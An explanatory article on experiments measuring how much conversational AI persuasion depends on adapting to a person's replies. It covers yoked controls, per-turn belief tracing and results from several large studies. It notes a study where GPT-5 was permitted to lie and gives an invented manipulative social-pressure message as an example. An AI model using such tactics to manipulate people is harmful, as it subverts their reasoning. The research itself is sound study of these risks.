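# Evaluating AI persuasion that adapts to a person's replies during a conversation

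## What adaptive persuasion is and how its effect is measured

Persuasion is an attempt to change what another person believes or does by communicating with them. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write persuasive text on almost any subject, and researchers run experiments to measure how much people's opinions change when they read that text or talk with the model. In adaptive persuasion, the model holds a conversation and chooses each message based on the person's previous replies. How much this ability matters is still disputed, because a conversation also gives the person a lot of information, which might change their opinion just as much on its own.

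In an invented example, a town is consulting on a plan to close the street outside a primary school to cars for half an hour each morning, and a model is trying to persuade a mother who is inclined to oppose it. Its first message is about exhaust fumes. She replies that the air is fine and her problem is getting to work, because she drops off two children at 8.40 and her shift across town starts at nine. The model then drops the argument about fumes and explains that the plan keeps a drop-off bay round the corner, with staff to walk the children in, and that queuing at the gate already takes her longer than using the bay would. If she were instead given a three-hundred-word leaflet on fumes, accidents and noise, it might mention the drop-off bay if its writer had guessed well, but the text would stay the same whatever she thought or said.

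The *persuader* is the party, model or human, trying to change someone's belief or action, and the *target* is the person they are trying to persuade. Here, the model is the persuader and the mother is the target. A *turn* is one message from the target and the persuader's reply to it. The leaflet is a *static message*, a persuasive text fixed in advance. Persuasion is *closed-loop* when each message depends on the target's replies so far, and *open-loop* when none do.

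### The persuader as a rule

Let m₀ be the persuader's opening message, rₜ the target's reply at turn t, and mₜ the persuader's answer to it. When the time comes to choose mₜ, the persuader has the history hₜ = (m₀, r₁, m₁, …, rₜ). A closed-loop persuader is a rule π that turns this history into the next message:

mₜ = π(hₜ)

*DiPS* (2026), a paper on persuasion in high-stakes dialogue, uses the same formulation with different notation, but adds the target's actual state of mind, which shifts after each message and which the persuader can't see. The replies are only evidence about it. This makes the formulation a partially observable Markov decision process. At each step, the rule in *DiPS* uses the history to select one of several ready-made persuasion policies. Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation*, likewise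 have the rule choose a strategy, which then shapes the wording. They train it with rewards for progress towards a donation and penalties when the target has a change of mind. They also count turns differently, treating each speaker's utterance as a separate turn, so their ten-turn dialogue has about five messages from each speaker.

Removing the target's replies from the history gives the rule mₜ = π(m₀, m₁, …, mₜ₋₁), in which nothing on the right-hand side depends on the target. If the rule involves no chance, m₀ determines every later message, so the whole sequence is fixed before the target replies and is equivalent to a static message delivered in parts. If the rule does involve chance, different targets can get different messages, but the differences don't depend on anything about the targets.

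A toy calculation illustrates how much a fixed message can lose by not adapting. Suppose that targets have one of three worries, in equal numbers, and that an answer to a person's own worry moves them 9 points while an answer to another worry moves them 3. A fixed message with room for one answer moves people (9 + 3 + 3) / 3 = 5 points on average, while a persuader who learns each person's worry first moves them 9. If the fixed message has room for all three answers, and the extra paragraphs do no harm, it also achieves 9. Adaptation helps most when the message must be short or the reader is impatient. Otherwise, a persuader can replace at least some of it by including more answers. A simple comparison between a chat and a leaflet therefore does not show how much adapting to replies contributed. One remedy is a yoked control, a group whose members see messages written in reply to someone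 else.

The best closed-loop rule always does at least as well as the best open-loop rule, because it can ignore the replies. A particular language model that adapts to replies can still do worse than the best open-loop rule, because it may concede a point needlessly or follow the target off the subject.

### Adapting to replies and knowing things in advance

A persuader can also tailor messages to facts known before the conversation, such as the target's age, party or initial opinion. This is *profile-based personalisation*, which political campaigners usually call microtargeting. In the notation above, the rule then has a second input, mₜ = π(x, hₜ), where x is the profile and stays fixed throughout the conversation. A static message can also use x. If the council had already known that the mother worked shifts, it could have sent her a leaflet that opened with the drop-off bay.

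Experimenters can vary the profile and the live exchange separately. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had people debate either a human or OpenAI's GPT-4, and gave some opponents six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Every debate was live, so comparing opponents with and without these facts isolates the effect of the profile. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) used four persuasive conditions. Two were single messages, one generic and one microtargeted. The other two were six-turn conversations, one using direct argument and one using motivational interviewing, in which the model draws out the person's own reasons for changing position.

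Confusing tailoring to a profile with live adaptation to a person's replies makes results easy to misread. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on 76,977 people in the United Kingdom and found that personalisation added only 0.43 points on a 100-point scale. That figure compares conversations with and without a profile. The model saw the person's replies in both, so the comparison shows that the profile added little but doesn't measure the effect of live adaptation. The distinction is slightly blurred because one of the study's methods gave the model the participant's written explanation of their initial opinion, which is similar to a first reply. Zeng and colleagues' system is a borderline case in the other direction, since it predicts the person's personality, as a profile might, but makes a new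 prediction from the latest exchange and so adapts live.

### Persuasion and manipulation

If the model had instead told the mother that all the other parents walk and that the head teacher has noticed who doesn't, her view might have shifted just as much. Many people would call this approach manipulation, but there is no agreed line between persuasion and manipulation.

Part of the disagreement is over what "persuasion" means. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) use the word to cover both rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't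 panic, yet*, Simon (2026) uses "persuasion" to mean giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, which excludes manipulation.

Deciding which acts belong on which side is the more serious difficulty. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that their distinction is "hard to sustain in practice", and give the example of a fitness coach who cites sound evidence about exercise while also shaming the client's body. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) sorts most philosophical accounts into three families: manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, and as pressure. Each faces objections. If manipulation has to be hidden, nagging does not qualify, because everyone notices it. Defining manipulation as trickery covers gaslighting but not plain peer pressure. If every non-rational influence counts, so does a graphic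 warning about smoking, which seems wrong. Some philosophers conclude that "manipulation" has no single definition.

A change of opinion does not reveal how the persuader produced it. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind separate two harms. Process harm occurs whenever someone tries to subvert a person's reasoning, even if the attempt fails, while outcome harm requires that the person's belief or behaviour change to their detriment. The researchers therefore count manipulative cues in the model's messages separately from changes in participants' beliefs and behaviour. They call the second measure "persuasive efficacy" because honest argument may have contributed to it. Live adaptation makes it harder to tell how a change was produced, because a reply that reveals a worry shows the persuader a concern that can be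 answered honestly or exploited. El-Sayed and colleagues list such adaptation first among their reasons for thinking that generative AI carries new risks.

### The basic experiment

Most of the evidence comes from randomised experiments that share a basic design. In Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' version, participants first rated their agreement with statements on a political issue from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned them to groups. People in the treatment group talked with a model instructed to argue for a set position. These conversations lasted between two and ten turns, with an average of seven turns over nine minutes. Afterwards, everyone rated the same statements again.

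The control group has to do something in the meantime. With an *active control*, its members have a conversation of the same kind on an unrelated, non-persuasive topic. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had their control group chat with an AI about something neutral and non-political. Both groups then spend time typing to a machine, and whatever that does to people's answers by itself cancels out. The *persuasive effect* is what remains:

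persuasive effect = average final opinion in the treatment group − average final opinion in the control group

Researchers code the scale so that higher scores always mean views closer to the persuader's position. If the treatment group's final average is 62 and the control group's is 50, the effect is 62 − 50 = 12 points.

Initial opinions do not appear in this formula because random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, apart from chance differences. They are still worth collecting, because adjusting for them removes much of the ordinary variation between people and makes the estimate more precise. But researchers should not treat the treatment group's change from before to after as the effect. Suppose both groups in the example began at 47. The treatment group rose by 15 points, but the control group, which chatted about something else, also rose by 3, so the estimated effect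 is 12 points.

Some designs make such drift more likely. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, have the persuader support a proposition if the target starts at 50 or below and oppose it otherwise, so it always pushes towards the other half of the scale. Someone who answers 95 on a whim will probably answer a little lower the second time whatever happens in between, and a before-and-after comparison would score this as persuasion. Their control group rates one proposition, such as whether social media make people stupid, while discussing another, such as whether dogs are better than cats. (They also collect a turn-level belief report, a fresh rating after each persuader message, since two ratings cannot show when a belief moved.)

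Studies usually report effects in percentage points or standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval. A percentage point is one step on a 0 to 100 scale, so a rise from 50 to 62 is 12 percentage points, though it is also a 24 per cent increase. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around their average. If the standard deviation is 30 points, a 12-point effect equals 0.4 standard deviations. A 95 per cent confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true effect in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of the experiment. With 500 people in each group and a standard deviation of 30 points, the interval around 12 would run from roughly 8.3 to 15.7. The personalisation result of 0.43 points had an interval from 0.22 to 0.64, so the effect is small but probably real.

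An average shift of 12 points can mean that everyone moved 12 points, or that a fifth of people moved 60 and the rest didn't move. Dropouts can also distort the average. If the people whom the persuader annoys most leave before the second rating, those who remain will look more persuadable than the original group. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues lost between 1.7 and 3.5 per cent of participants after assignment. To test whether this affected their findings, they replaced each missing final opinion with that person's initial one, which assumes the conversation had no effect, and their main results held.

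Control groups also differ between studies, which makes published effects harder to compare even though they share a scale. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) used an unrelated video or a blank page as the control. Akbulut and colleagues had their control group read static information cards that favoured one side. An effect measured against those cards is the conversation's effect beyond that of a one-sided text, so it would probably be smaller than the same conversation's effect measured against a blank page.

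### The early single-message tests

Many early evaluations involved no conversation. A well-known example is Anthropic's *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (April 2024), which used 56 claims on less polarised subjects, such as the rules for AI companions. People and several of Anthropic's Claude models wrote arguments of about 250 words for each claim. The 3,832 participants each rated a claim from 1 to 7, read one argument for it and rated it again. Newer models were more persuasive than older ones of the same class, and the most persuasive, Claude 3 Opus, did not differ significantly from the human writers.

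This design has practical advantages. A single message costs little to produce and takes a minute or two to read. Several people can rate exactly the same text, whereas no two conversations are alike, and researchers can compare a model's argument with a human's of the same length. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey of the field by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), also attributes the dominance of one-way messages to their being relatively easy to test. This research also raised a useful point about measurement. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (2025) noted that people can think well of a message without changing their minds, which is a reason to measure opinions as well as asking readers how convincing a text was.

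Anthropic's control was weaker than the active control described above. Participants in it read arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and their opinions barely changed. But few people could be persuaded to doubt such facts, so the result doesn't show how much ratings of a debatable policy would drift without any argument.

The larger omission, which Anthropic itself pointed out, is that much persuasion happens through questions, objections and answers over time. A single-message test measures only m₀, in the notation used earlier. *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (2024) has the same limit. It concluded that making models bigger would not add much to the persuasiveness of their static messages. If two models opened with the same good essay, they would score equally on such a test, even if one then answered every objection well and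 the other handled them all badly.

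## Experiments comparing a conversation with a fixed message

If answering a person's objections makes a model more persuasive, people who chat with it should change their minds more than people who read a single message it wrote. Several research groups have tested this and found conflicting results.

The strongest evidence that conversation persuades more than a fixed message comes from two of the three experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. Some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead of chatting. GPT-4o wrote the message in one experiment and the newer GPT-4.5 wrote it in the other. Talking with GPT-4o moved opinions 2.94 points further than reading its message, an increase of 41 per cent. With GPT-4.5 the gap was 3.60 points, or 52 per cent. These percentages imply that the static messages moved people by about 7 points and the conversations by a little over 10. The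 messages, which take about a minute to read, therefore had roughly two-thirds of the effect of the chats, which lasted nine minutes on average.

Argyle and colleagues found no advantage for conversation over a single message. In May 2024 they ran two experiments in the United States, one about immigration with 1,862 people and one about political topics in school classrooms with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against whatever view the participant already held. Each experiment had four persuasive groups and two control groups, with about 300 people in each group. The control groups read about or discussed board games. Most of the persuasive conditions moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 points. The researchers had predicted that both kinds of conversation would beat both kinds of single message, but one generic message did about as well as six turns of direct argument. Their design could detect differences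 of 2 points or more, and they later estimated that it could detect differences as small as about 1.5.

Motivational interviewing, which the researchers had expected to do best, was often the weakest approach and had no clear effect on views about immigration. The model in that condition responded closely to what each person said, but it had been told not to introduce new arguments.

A smaller study in Hebrew, *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (Havin and Kleinman, 2025), also found no difference. Its 200 participants answered five yes-or-no policy questions, such as whether to tax foods high in saturated fat. Fifty of them then discussed the questions with a GPT-4 bot on Telegram, and another fifty read one paragraph that the bot had written on each question. (The other hundred had human partners or human-written paragraphs.) People changed 19.2 per cent of their answers after the chat and 18.4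 per cent after the paragraphs.

That is weak evidence that the two formats are equal. If we treat the answers as independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval around the gap of 0.8 points runs from about −6 to +8. A chat that changed 41 per cent more answers than the paragraphs, matching the GPT-4o result above, would produce a gap of 7.5 points, which is just inside the interval. The study also lacked a group that received no persuasion. The bot's opinions were random, so it sometimes agreed with the participant from the start, and a changed answer wasn't necessarily a move towards the persuader's opinion.

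*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) compared eight results from single messages with four from interactive exchanges and found no significant difference in how persuasive models were relative to humans. This doesn't settle whether conversation is more persuasive than a fixed message, because a benefit that was equal for humans and models would leave the gap between them unchanged.

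### Why the results might differ

The two large studies conflict less than they seem to. If conversation adds a fixed 3 points or so to the effect of a single message, Argyle and colleagues should have detected it. But conversation might instead multiply that effect, by 1.41 or 1.52 on Hackenburg and colleagues' figures. For single-message effects of 2.5 to 4 points, that would add only 1 to 2.1 points, and much of that range is too small for Argyle and colleagues to have detected reliably. This doesn't fully reconcile the studies, because some of the single messages in Argyle and colleagues' experiments did slightly better than the chats, whereas even a small benefit from conversation should have tended to make the chats do better.

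The single messages also differed in effect, moving people by about 7 points in one study and about 3 in the other, so something that affects both formats must explain part of the disagreement. The choice of topics is a plausible explanation. Immigration and classroom politics are bitterly contested in the United States, and many people there have already heard the main arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues spread their conversations over 707 British political issues, many of them probably less familiar. The way each team measured opinion may also matter. Argyle and colleagues averaged answers about three separate policies (for immigration, these were border spending, the number of immigrants and visa rules for businesses), whereas Hackenburg and colleagues asked about the specific stance the model had defended. It is probably easier to shift an answer about the exact claim being argued than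 a broad attitude.

The models also differed, and training can change a model's persuasiveness by several points. Instructions matter too. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, telling the model to focus on facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 when they simply told it to be as persuasive as it could. An instruction to use deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the other person's views at length before arguing, did worse than the simple instruction. A model that uses its early turns to draw out someone's views has fewer left for evidence, so conversations can differ considerably depending on the prompt.

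Length is harder to judge. Six turns is close to an average of seven, and one more turn would probably add little, because *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) found that people changed their stance less and less often as a chat with a model went on. The difference in time is larger, since Argyle and colleagues describe their treatments as lasting from seconds to a few minutes at most. If their participants hurried through the six compulsory turns, the chats may have offered little more than the single message did.

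No experiment has tested any of these explanations by changing one factor at a time. For now, the evidence suggests that conversation can be more persuasive than a short message, at least with recent models on a broad range of issues, but may not always be.

### Keeping the content the same

Hackenburg and colleagues write that their results "conclusively demonstrate" the greater immediate impact of conversation. Their evidence is strong for conversation as a whole, but it doesn't isolate the effect of adaptation. The people who chatted also received more text, thought about the issue for longer and had to put their own views into words, and any of these could have changed their opinions.

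The most obvious rival explanation is that the chat contains more information than the message. Researchers often measure information by claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims the persuader makes in a conversation. Across Hackenburg and colleagues' prompts, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. At that rate, the chat would need about ten more claims than the message to explain a 3-point gap. The average conversation contained only 5.6 claims, although this average includes much weaker models than GPT-4o. So the number of claims probably doesn't explain the whole gap. This calculation is rough, because a rate estimated by comparing prompts might not apply when comparing a chat with a fixed message.

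Argyle and colleagues checked whether their conditions made the same case. They had GPT-4o summarise the core argument of each text in one sentence, converted the summaries into numerical representations of their meaning, and found that the conditions overlapped heavily. This rules out the possibility that the chats and the single messages argued for different things, but it doesn't show that they offered the same number of reasons, because a long case and a short one may have the same one-sentence summary.

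In *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince*, Alavi, Wang and colleagues (2026) controlled the content more tightly. They prepared five arguments for recycling and five for using public transport, and paired each with a fact, such as that recycling aluminium saves up to 95 per cent of the energy needed to produce new metal. Participants received the five arguments on one topic through an essay, a chatbot or a text-based adventure game. In the chat and the game, software tracked which facts had come up, added the missing ones to the model's instructions and disabled the button for ending the session until all five had appeared.

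Afterwards, 79 per cent of the chat group (11 of 14 people) said the topic had become more important to them, compared with 29 per cent of the essay group (4 of 14). This difference comes from two small groups whose members judged their own change after the event. The groups did not differ significantly in whether they had come to think the actions more effective, and 29 per cent of each reported a stronger intention to act. Most participants already recycled or used public transport often, which left little room for stronger intentions.

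Even here, the conditions differed in more than adaptation. The chats lasted nearly ten minutes on average, probably much longer than it took to read the five-point essay. The third format, a game, responded to players' choices and took about thirteen minutes, yet only 14 per cent of players said the topic had become more important to them. Some found the story unrealistic, and responding to people's input does not make a format persuasive if they don't believe the response.

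A larger pair of experiments compared a debunking chat with a list of facts. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, recruited Americans within days of two shootings, the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Participants described what they thought had happened, then rated a model's summary of their view from 0 to 100. Half then had at least five rounds of conversation with Google's Gemini, which tried to talk them out of any conspiracy theory. A quarter read a list of 15 fact-checked points about the shooting, with citations. The remaining quarter, an active control group, debated with Gemini whether cats or dogs make better companions.

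The first experiment had 789 participants, and the main analysis covered the 472 who held a conspiracy belief about the Trump shooting. Among them, the debunking chat lowered belief by 6.95 points more than the chat about pets and by 5.60 points more than the fact sheet. For the 1,042 believers in the Kirk experiment, the differences were 7.48 and 6.48 points. The fact sheet therefore lowered belief by only about 1 point more than the chat about pets in each experiment. An earlier version of the paper gave the effect in the Trump experiment as 0.38 standard deviations, which is the difference from the chat about pets. The difference from the fact sheet was 0.32 standard deviations.

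The fact sheet appeared to have almost no effect, but it differed from the chat in content as well as format, so we can't tell from these results how much the conversation itself mattered. The fact sheet reported what was known about the Trump shooting, whereas Gemini argued against the conspiracy theory. The public knew very little about the gunman at the time, and Gemini relied less on facts than models had in earlier debunking chats about well-known conspiracies. It more often recommended caution while so much was unknown, and asked people what evidence would change their minds. A general list of facts offers little of this, and it can't address every reader's theory. A fairer comparison would have used a static message that made the same arguments as the chat.

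Dropouts also complicate the comparison. In the Trump experiment, 32 people left during the debunking chat and none left while reading the fact sheet. The researchers' main analysis assumed that those who left had not changed their minds. When they instead assumed the worst case, that the chat had driven away the people it would have persuaded least, the difference between the chat and the fact sheet remained distinguishable from zero in the Kirk experiment but not in the Trump experiment.

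*Just the facts* instead kept the conversation and varied what the model did in it, assigning 1,297 people to eight versions of a debunking dialogue with GPT-4. Belief in conspiracies fell when the researchers told participants that the AI aimed to change their minds, when they asked participants to debate the AI, when the model offered facts without otherwise trying to persuade, and when it was concise. The effect disappeared only when the model had to persuade people without presenting counterevidence.

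The model in that version could still read and respond to every reply, so adaptation without evidence had no measurable effect. Scientific American reported a similar but weaker pattern in election experiments, where chatbots were less persuasive when they didn't support their arguments with evidence. *Just the facts* did not test whether evidence works as well without adaptation, because everyone who received evidence got it from a model that was responding to them, and the researchers attribute its success to counterarguments aimed at each person's own reasons for believing. The success of the concise version also counts against the idea that more text means more persuasion. However, with an average of about 160 people per version, the experiment could easily have missed moderate differences between the versions that worked.

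A friendly or human manner doesn't seem to matter either. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had 955 people talk with a model that argued against one of their unfounded beliefs. Neither giving the model a human-like conversational tone nor introducing it as a human expert rather than an AI made a significant difference. Any benefit of conversation therefore most likely comes from the substance of the replies, where the effects of adaptation and information are hardest to tell apart.

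### The missing experiment

To separate them, experimenters need a group that reads as much text as the conversation group, in as many messages and over as long a time, but whose replies don't affect what it reads. A yoked control is such a group. In the school street example, suppose the council's model has already talked with the mother who works shifts. The experimenters then pair her with a father who started with a similar opinion of the plan. He types his own replies, but after each one he sees the next message that the model wrote to her. If the experimenters use every conversation exactly once in this way, the two groups read identical words and differ only in how well the messages fit their readers.

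With a static-message group and an active control as well, the total effect splits into three parts:

conversation − control = (conversation − yoked) + (yoked − static) + (static − control)

Each term is a group's average final opinion. The first difference on the right is the effect of receiving replies written for the participant. The second is the effect of the other things a conversation adds, such as more text, more time and the effort of typing. The last is the effect of an ordinary persuasive message.

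Suppose the control group ends at 50, the static group at 57 and the conversation group at 60, which is close to what Hackenburg and colleagues' results imply. The total effect is 10 points, and the static message accounts for 7 of them. How the other 3 divide depends entirely on the yoked group:

| Yoked group's average | Conversation − yoked | Yoked − static | Static − control | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
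| 59.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 7 | 10 |
| 58.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 7 | 10 |
| 57.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 7 | 10 |

In the top row, adaptation hardly matters, and a persuader could get nearly the same result by sending everyone more material. In the bottom row, the extra material has almost no effect unless it is tailored to the person's replies. Existing studies that compare a conversation with a static message are compatible with either case.

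No published study of AI persuasion appears to have included a yoked group. Havin and Kleinman call for related experiments that systematically vary the number of arguments and the length of the interaction, and Costello and colleagues suggest varying conversation length and the degree of tailoring. A related study, *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), examines a chatbot's hidden adaptation to the heart rate and pupil size of 24 participants, who argued with it aloud while wearing virtual-reality headsets. Because the chatbot and the participant exchanged arguments in every session, the design concerns the value of an additional signal, not the value of responding to what people say.

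### Problems with yoked messages

The yoked control has a serious flaw, which is that the model's replies may not fit what the person says. Suppose the father objects that delivery vans won't be able to reach his shop, and the model replies that it understands how tight the mornings are with two children to drop off. He will probably decide that the chatbot is broken or isn't listening, and he may then dismiss even its good arguments. The experiment would then compare a conversation that adapts with one that seems to ignore him, when the comparison of interest is with a competent persuader that doesn't adapt.

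This inflates the apparent value of adaptation. In the middle row of the table, the yoked group would have ended at 58.5. If irritation at irrelevant replies lowers that by 3 points to 55.5, the estimated value of adaptation triples from 1.5 to 4.5 points, and the other benefits of conversation appear to be −1.5. The total is still 10, so the error can't be seen in the total. The negative value is a clue, but a smaller bias might not produce one.

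Experimenters could reduce the problem by pairing people who gave similar reasons for their initial opinions, as well as similar ratings. But closer matching also makes a yoked reply more likely to answer what its new reader said, so the comparison understates the value of adaptation. Experimenters could also have a model remove phrases such as "as you said" from the messages, as long as it edits the conversation group's messages in the same way. At a minimum, they should ask everyone afterwards whether the chatbot understood them. If the yoked group says no far more often, and the people who say no are also the least persuaded, incoherence probably made the messages less persuasive. However, people who reject an argument may also be more inclined to say that the chatbot misunderstood them.

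A length-matched essay avoids the incoherence. It contains as many words and claims as a typical conversation but presents them as one continuous text. This is a much better comparison than a 200-word message when the question is about the amount of information. But people may skim a long essay, whereas in a chat they read a few sentences at a time and have to answer. The chat could then be more persuasive just because people pay closer attention, even if adapting to their replies has no effect. Experimenters could also limit the chat to as many words as a short message contains, though that would leave the model little room to respond.

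Another option is to give the persuader only the intake answers, which are the person's initial rating and their written explanation of it. The model writes its whole series of messages from these before the exchange begins. In the earlier notation, this is an open-loop persuader with a profile, mₜ = π(x, m₀, …, mₜ₋₁). Its messages can be coherent and relevant because the model writes them for this particular person, and each can end with a general question so that the person still has something to type. Comparing this group with a live conversation shows what the replies add beyond the intake answers. This is probably the more useful figure for deciding whether live chatbots need different rules from targeted advertising, but it doesn't capture the whole value of adaptation. If people put their main objection in the intake form, their replies will add little new information, and the gap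 will be small even if answering that objection is what changes minds.

These designs fail in different ways, so an experiment that used several would be more informative than one that used only yoked messages. It should also run each comparison with and without evidence, because the three parts may affect one another even though they always add up to the total. *Just the facts* suggests that adaptation may increase persuasion considerably when the model has evidence to tailor to the person, and hardly at all when it has none.

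The required sample would be manageable. If people's final opinions have a standard deviation of 20 points after adjusting for their initial opinions, researchers would need about 2,800 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 1.5-point difference between the conversation and yoked groups. Four groups of that size would total roughly 11,000 people, about a seventh of the number who took part in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments.

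## Measuring belief after every message

A comparison of final opinions can show that a conversation worked without showing which part of it did the work. Suppose two parents each rate the statement "The street outside the school should stay open to cars" at 70 out of 100, and a model then argues against it in four messages. Both parents rate the statement again after each message and once more at the end:

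| | Before | After message 1 | After message 2 | After message 3 | After message 4 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First parent | 70 | 66 | 62 | 58 | 54 | 54 |
| Second parent | 70 | 40 | 46 | 51 | 54 | 54 |

When a persuader supports some statements and opposes others, researchers need a score that counts movement in its direction as positive. Moore and colleagues use

stance-adjusted change = (b_post − b_pre) × s

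where b_pre and b_post are the first and last ratings, and s is 1 if the persuader supports the statement and −1 if it opposes it. For the first parent this gives (54 − 70) × (−1) = 16 points. The second parent also scores 16, although her opinion took a very different path.

The timing of a belief change helps show whether adaptation could have caused it. The model wrote its opening message before either parent had replied, so adaptation can't explain the second parent's 30-point drop. She then moved back 14 points during the messages that could have drawn on her replies. For the first parent, 12 of the 16 points came after messages that could adapt. But a trace shows only when a belief moved, not what would have happened without the later messages. The second parent might have drifted all the way back to 70 without them, in which case those messages preserved most of the effect.

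### The PersuasionTrace experiments

Moore and colleagues built a web platform, PersuasionTrace, to collect traces like these from real conversations, partly to check whether simulated targets change their minds as people do. Between January and May 2026 they recruited English speakers in the United States through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies. The persuader was OpenAI's GPT-5. Each person completed one round, which consisted of a first rating, a conversation and a final rating. The analysis covers 255 rounds. Most conversations had four turns, a ten-minute limit and a rating from 0 to 100 after every GPT-5 message.

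GPT-5's instructions allowed it to lie and limited each message to under 300 characters. Four messages therefore come to about 200 words at most, roughly the length of the static messages in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments.

The 255 people were spread thinly over five groups. Thirty-two debated set propositions by text and 24 by voice. Another 106 discussed a decision of their own, such as whether to leave a job for a less stressful one, and 84 discussed whether social media are making people stupid and also rated some related beliefs. The control group had nine people. The text, voice and personal-decision groups all moved significantly further in GPT-5's direction than the control group did. But a control group of nine is a weak baseline, and the groups may have differed in other ways because the researchers filled them by quota, some at different times.

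The main result about paths comes from the 84 people who discussed social media. Moore and colleagues divided their traces into two groups using k-means, an algorithm that sorts cases into a chosen number of groups by similarity. One group of 44 people ended only about 4 points closer to GPT-5's position on average. The other 40 moved a long way early on, drifted partway back and then levelled off, ending about 44 points closer on average. The average across all 84 people, about 23 points, is not typical of either group.

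K-means returns two groups whenever a researcher asks for two, even if people vary smoothly, so the split doesn't show that there are two types of people. Moore and colleagues accept that it mostly reflects how far people moved overall. Starting opinions also explain some of the split. Of the 84 people, 54 began at 65 or above, and those with higher first ratings were more likely to end up in the group that moved. Their ratings had more room to fall, and very high first ratings often drop a little anyway.

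The early movement is more relevant to adaptation because the persuader knows least about the target at the start. It fits the finding in *Beyond One-Way Influence* that people change their stance less often as a chat goes on. If larger studies find the same pattern, much of the effect of a short conversation may come from arguments that depend little on the target's replies.

The researchers also had a second model, GPT-5.1, score each persuader message for its appeals to logic, to emotion and to the speaker's own credibility. Among the 32 people in the standard text group, an increase of one standard deviation in appeals to credibility went with a belief shift about 10 points smaller. The p-value was 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, and the researchers had tested three kinds of appeal. The same increase in appeals to logic went with a shift about 9 points smaller. That result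 did not reach the threshold, but the two estimates are so close that there is little basis for treating them differently.

Moore and colleagues again found a negative association with credibility when they reanalysed 750 debates from Salvi and colleagues' data, which makes the finding more believable. But among the 84 people who discussed social media, credibility was not clearly associated with a person's group, while emotional appeals were associated with the larger shift. The researchers call the rhetoric analysis exploratory, which seems right.

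### Repeated questions and early endings

A participant in a four-turn conversation answers the same question six times within about ten minutes, and this may change the answers. Moore and colleagues point out that repeated questions may encourage people to settle on one answer, which would hide real changes in belief. Repeated questions could also increase the measured change, because people may take each one as a hint that they ought to have changed their minds, or read the messages more carefully because they know a question is coming.

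A control group that answers the same questions solves part of this problem, because any drift from repetition alone cancels out. But people's reluctance to change their last answer matters mainly when someone is arguing against it, so it would reduce belief change in the treatment group without affecting the control group. Moore and colleagues list no group that skipped the mid-conversation ratings, so we can't tell from their data how large this effect was.

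The remedy is to randomise some participants to answer only before and after the conversation. Suppose an experiment with four groups produced these invented final averages, coded so that higher means closer to the persuader:

| | Rating after every message | No ratings during the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive conversation | 58 | 61 |
| Unrelated conversation | 50 | 51 |
| Persuasive effect | 8 | 10 |

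Here the questions reduced the persuasive effect by 2 points. Detecting a difference of that size would take about 3,100 people per group, under the same assumptions as the yoked control calculation. A study that large would be expensive, but it would help researchers interpret many smaller ones.

Researchers can limit the problem more easily by interrupting each person only once, at a randomly chosen turn. With enough participants, the average at each turn still shows how the group's beliefs changed during the conversation. But researchers wouldn't have a full record for any one person, so they couldn't look for groups of people whose beliefs changed in different ways. Asking people afterwards how much the conversation changed their minds would avoid interruptions, but Moore and colleagues warn that standard questions about change suffer from response substitution, where people answer a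 different question from the one asked. For example, someone asked how far their view on school streets had moved might instead report how strongly they feel about the issue.

Traces are also hard to interpret when people can end the conversation early. Participants discussing their own decisions could take two to ten turns. If half the people in such a study moved 20 points after the first message and left after the second turn, while the rest never moved and stayed for eight turns, the average shift among those still talking would be 10 points at turn two and zero at turn three. The effect would seem to vanish even though nobody had changed their mind back.

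For this reason, experimenters should fix the number of turns if they want to compare one turn with the next. The 84 people in the cluster analysis all had four turns, so early endings don't explain why some of them drifted back. A fixed length makes some people carry on after they have run out of things to say. People can also still close the browser, so researchers need to report how many left each group. Randomly assigning people to two, four or eight turns would be even better, because the differences in final opinion would then show what the extra turns add.

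### Randomising one choice at a time

Better ratings would still not show which of the persuader's choices worked. GPT-5 wrote each message after reading the replies, and it may have used some tactics mainly on people who were resisting. If it appeals to its own credibility only when an argument has failed, those appeals will be correlated with small shifts in belief even if they help slightly. Controlling for initial opinion, as Moore and colleagues did, doesn't solve this, because the resistance shows up during the conversation.

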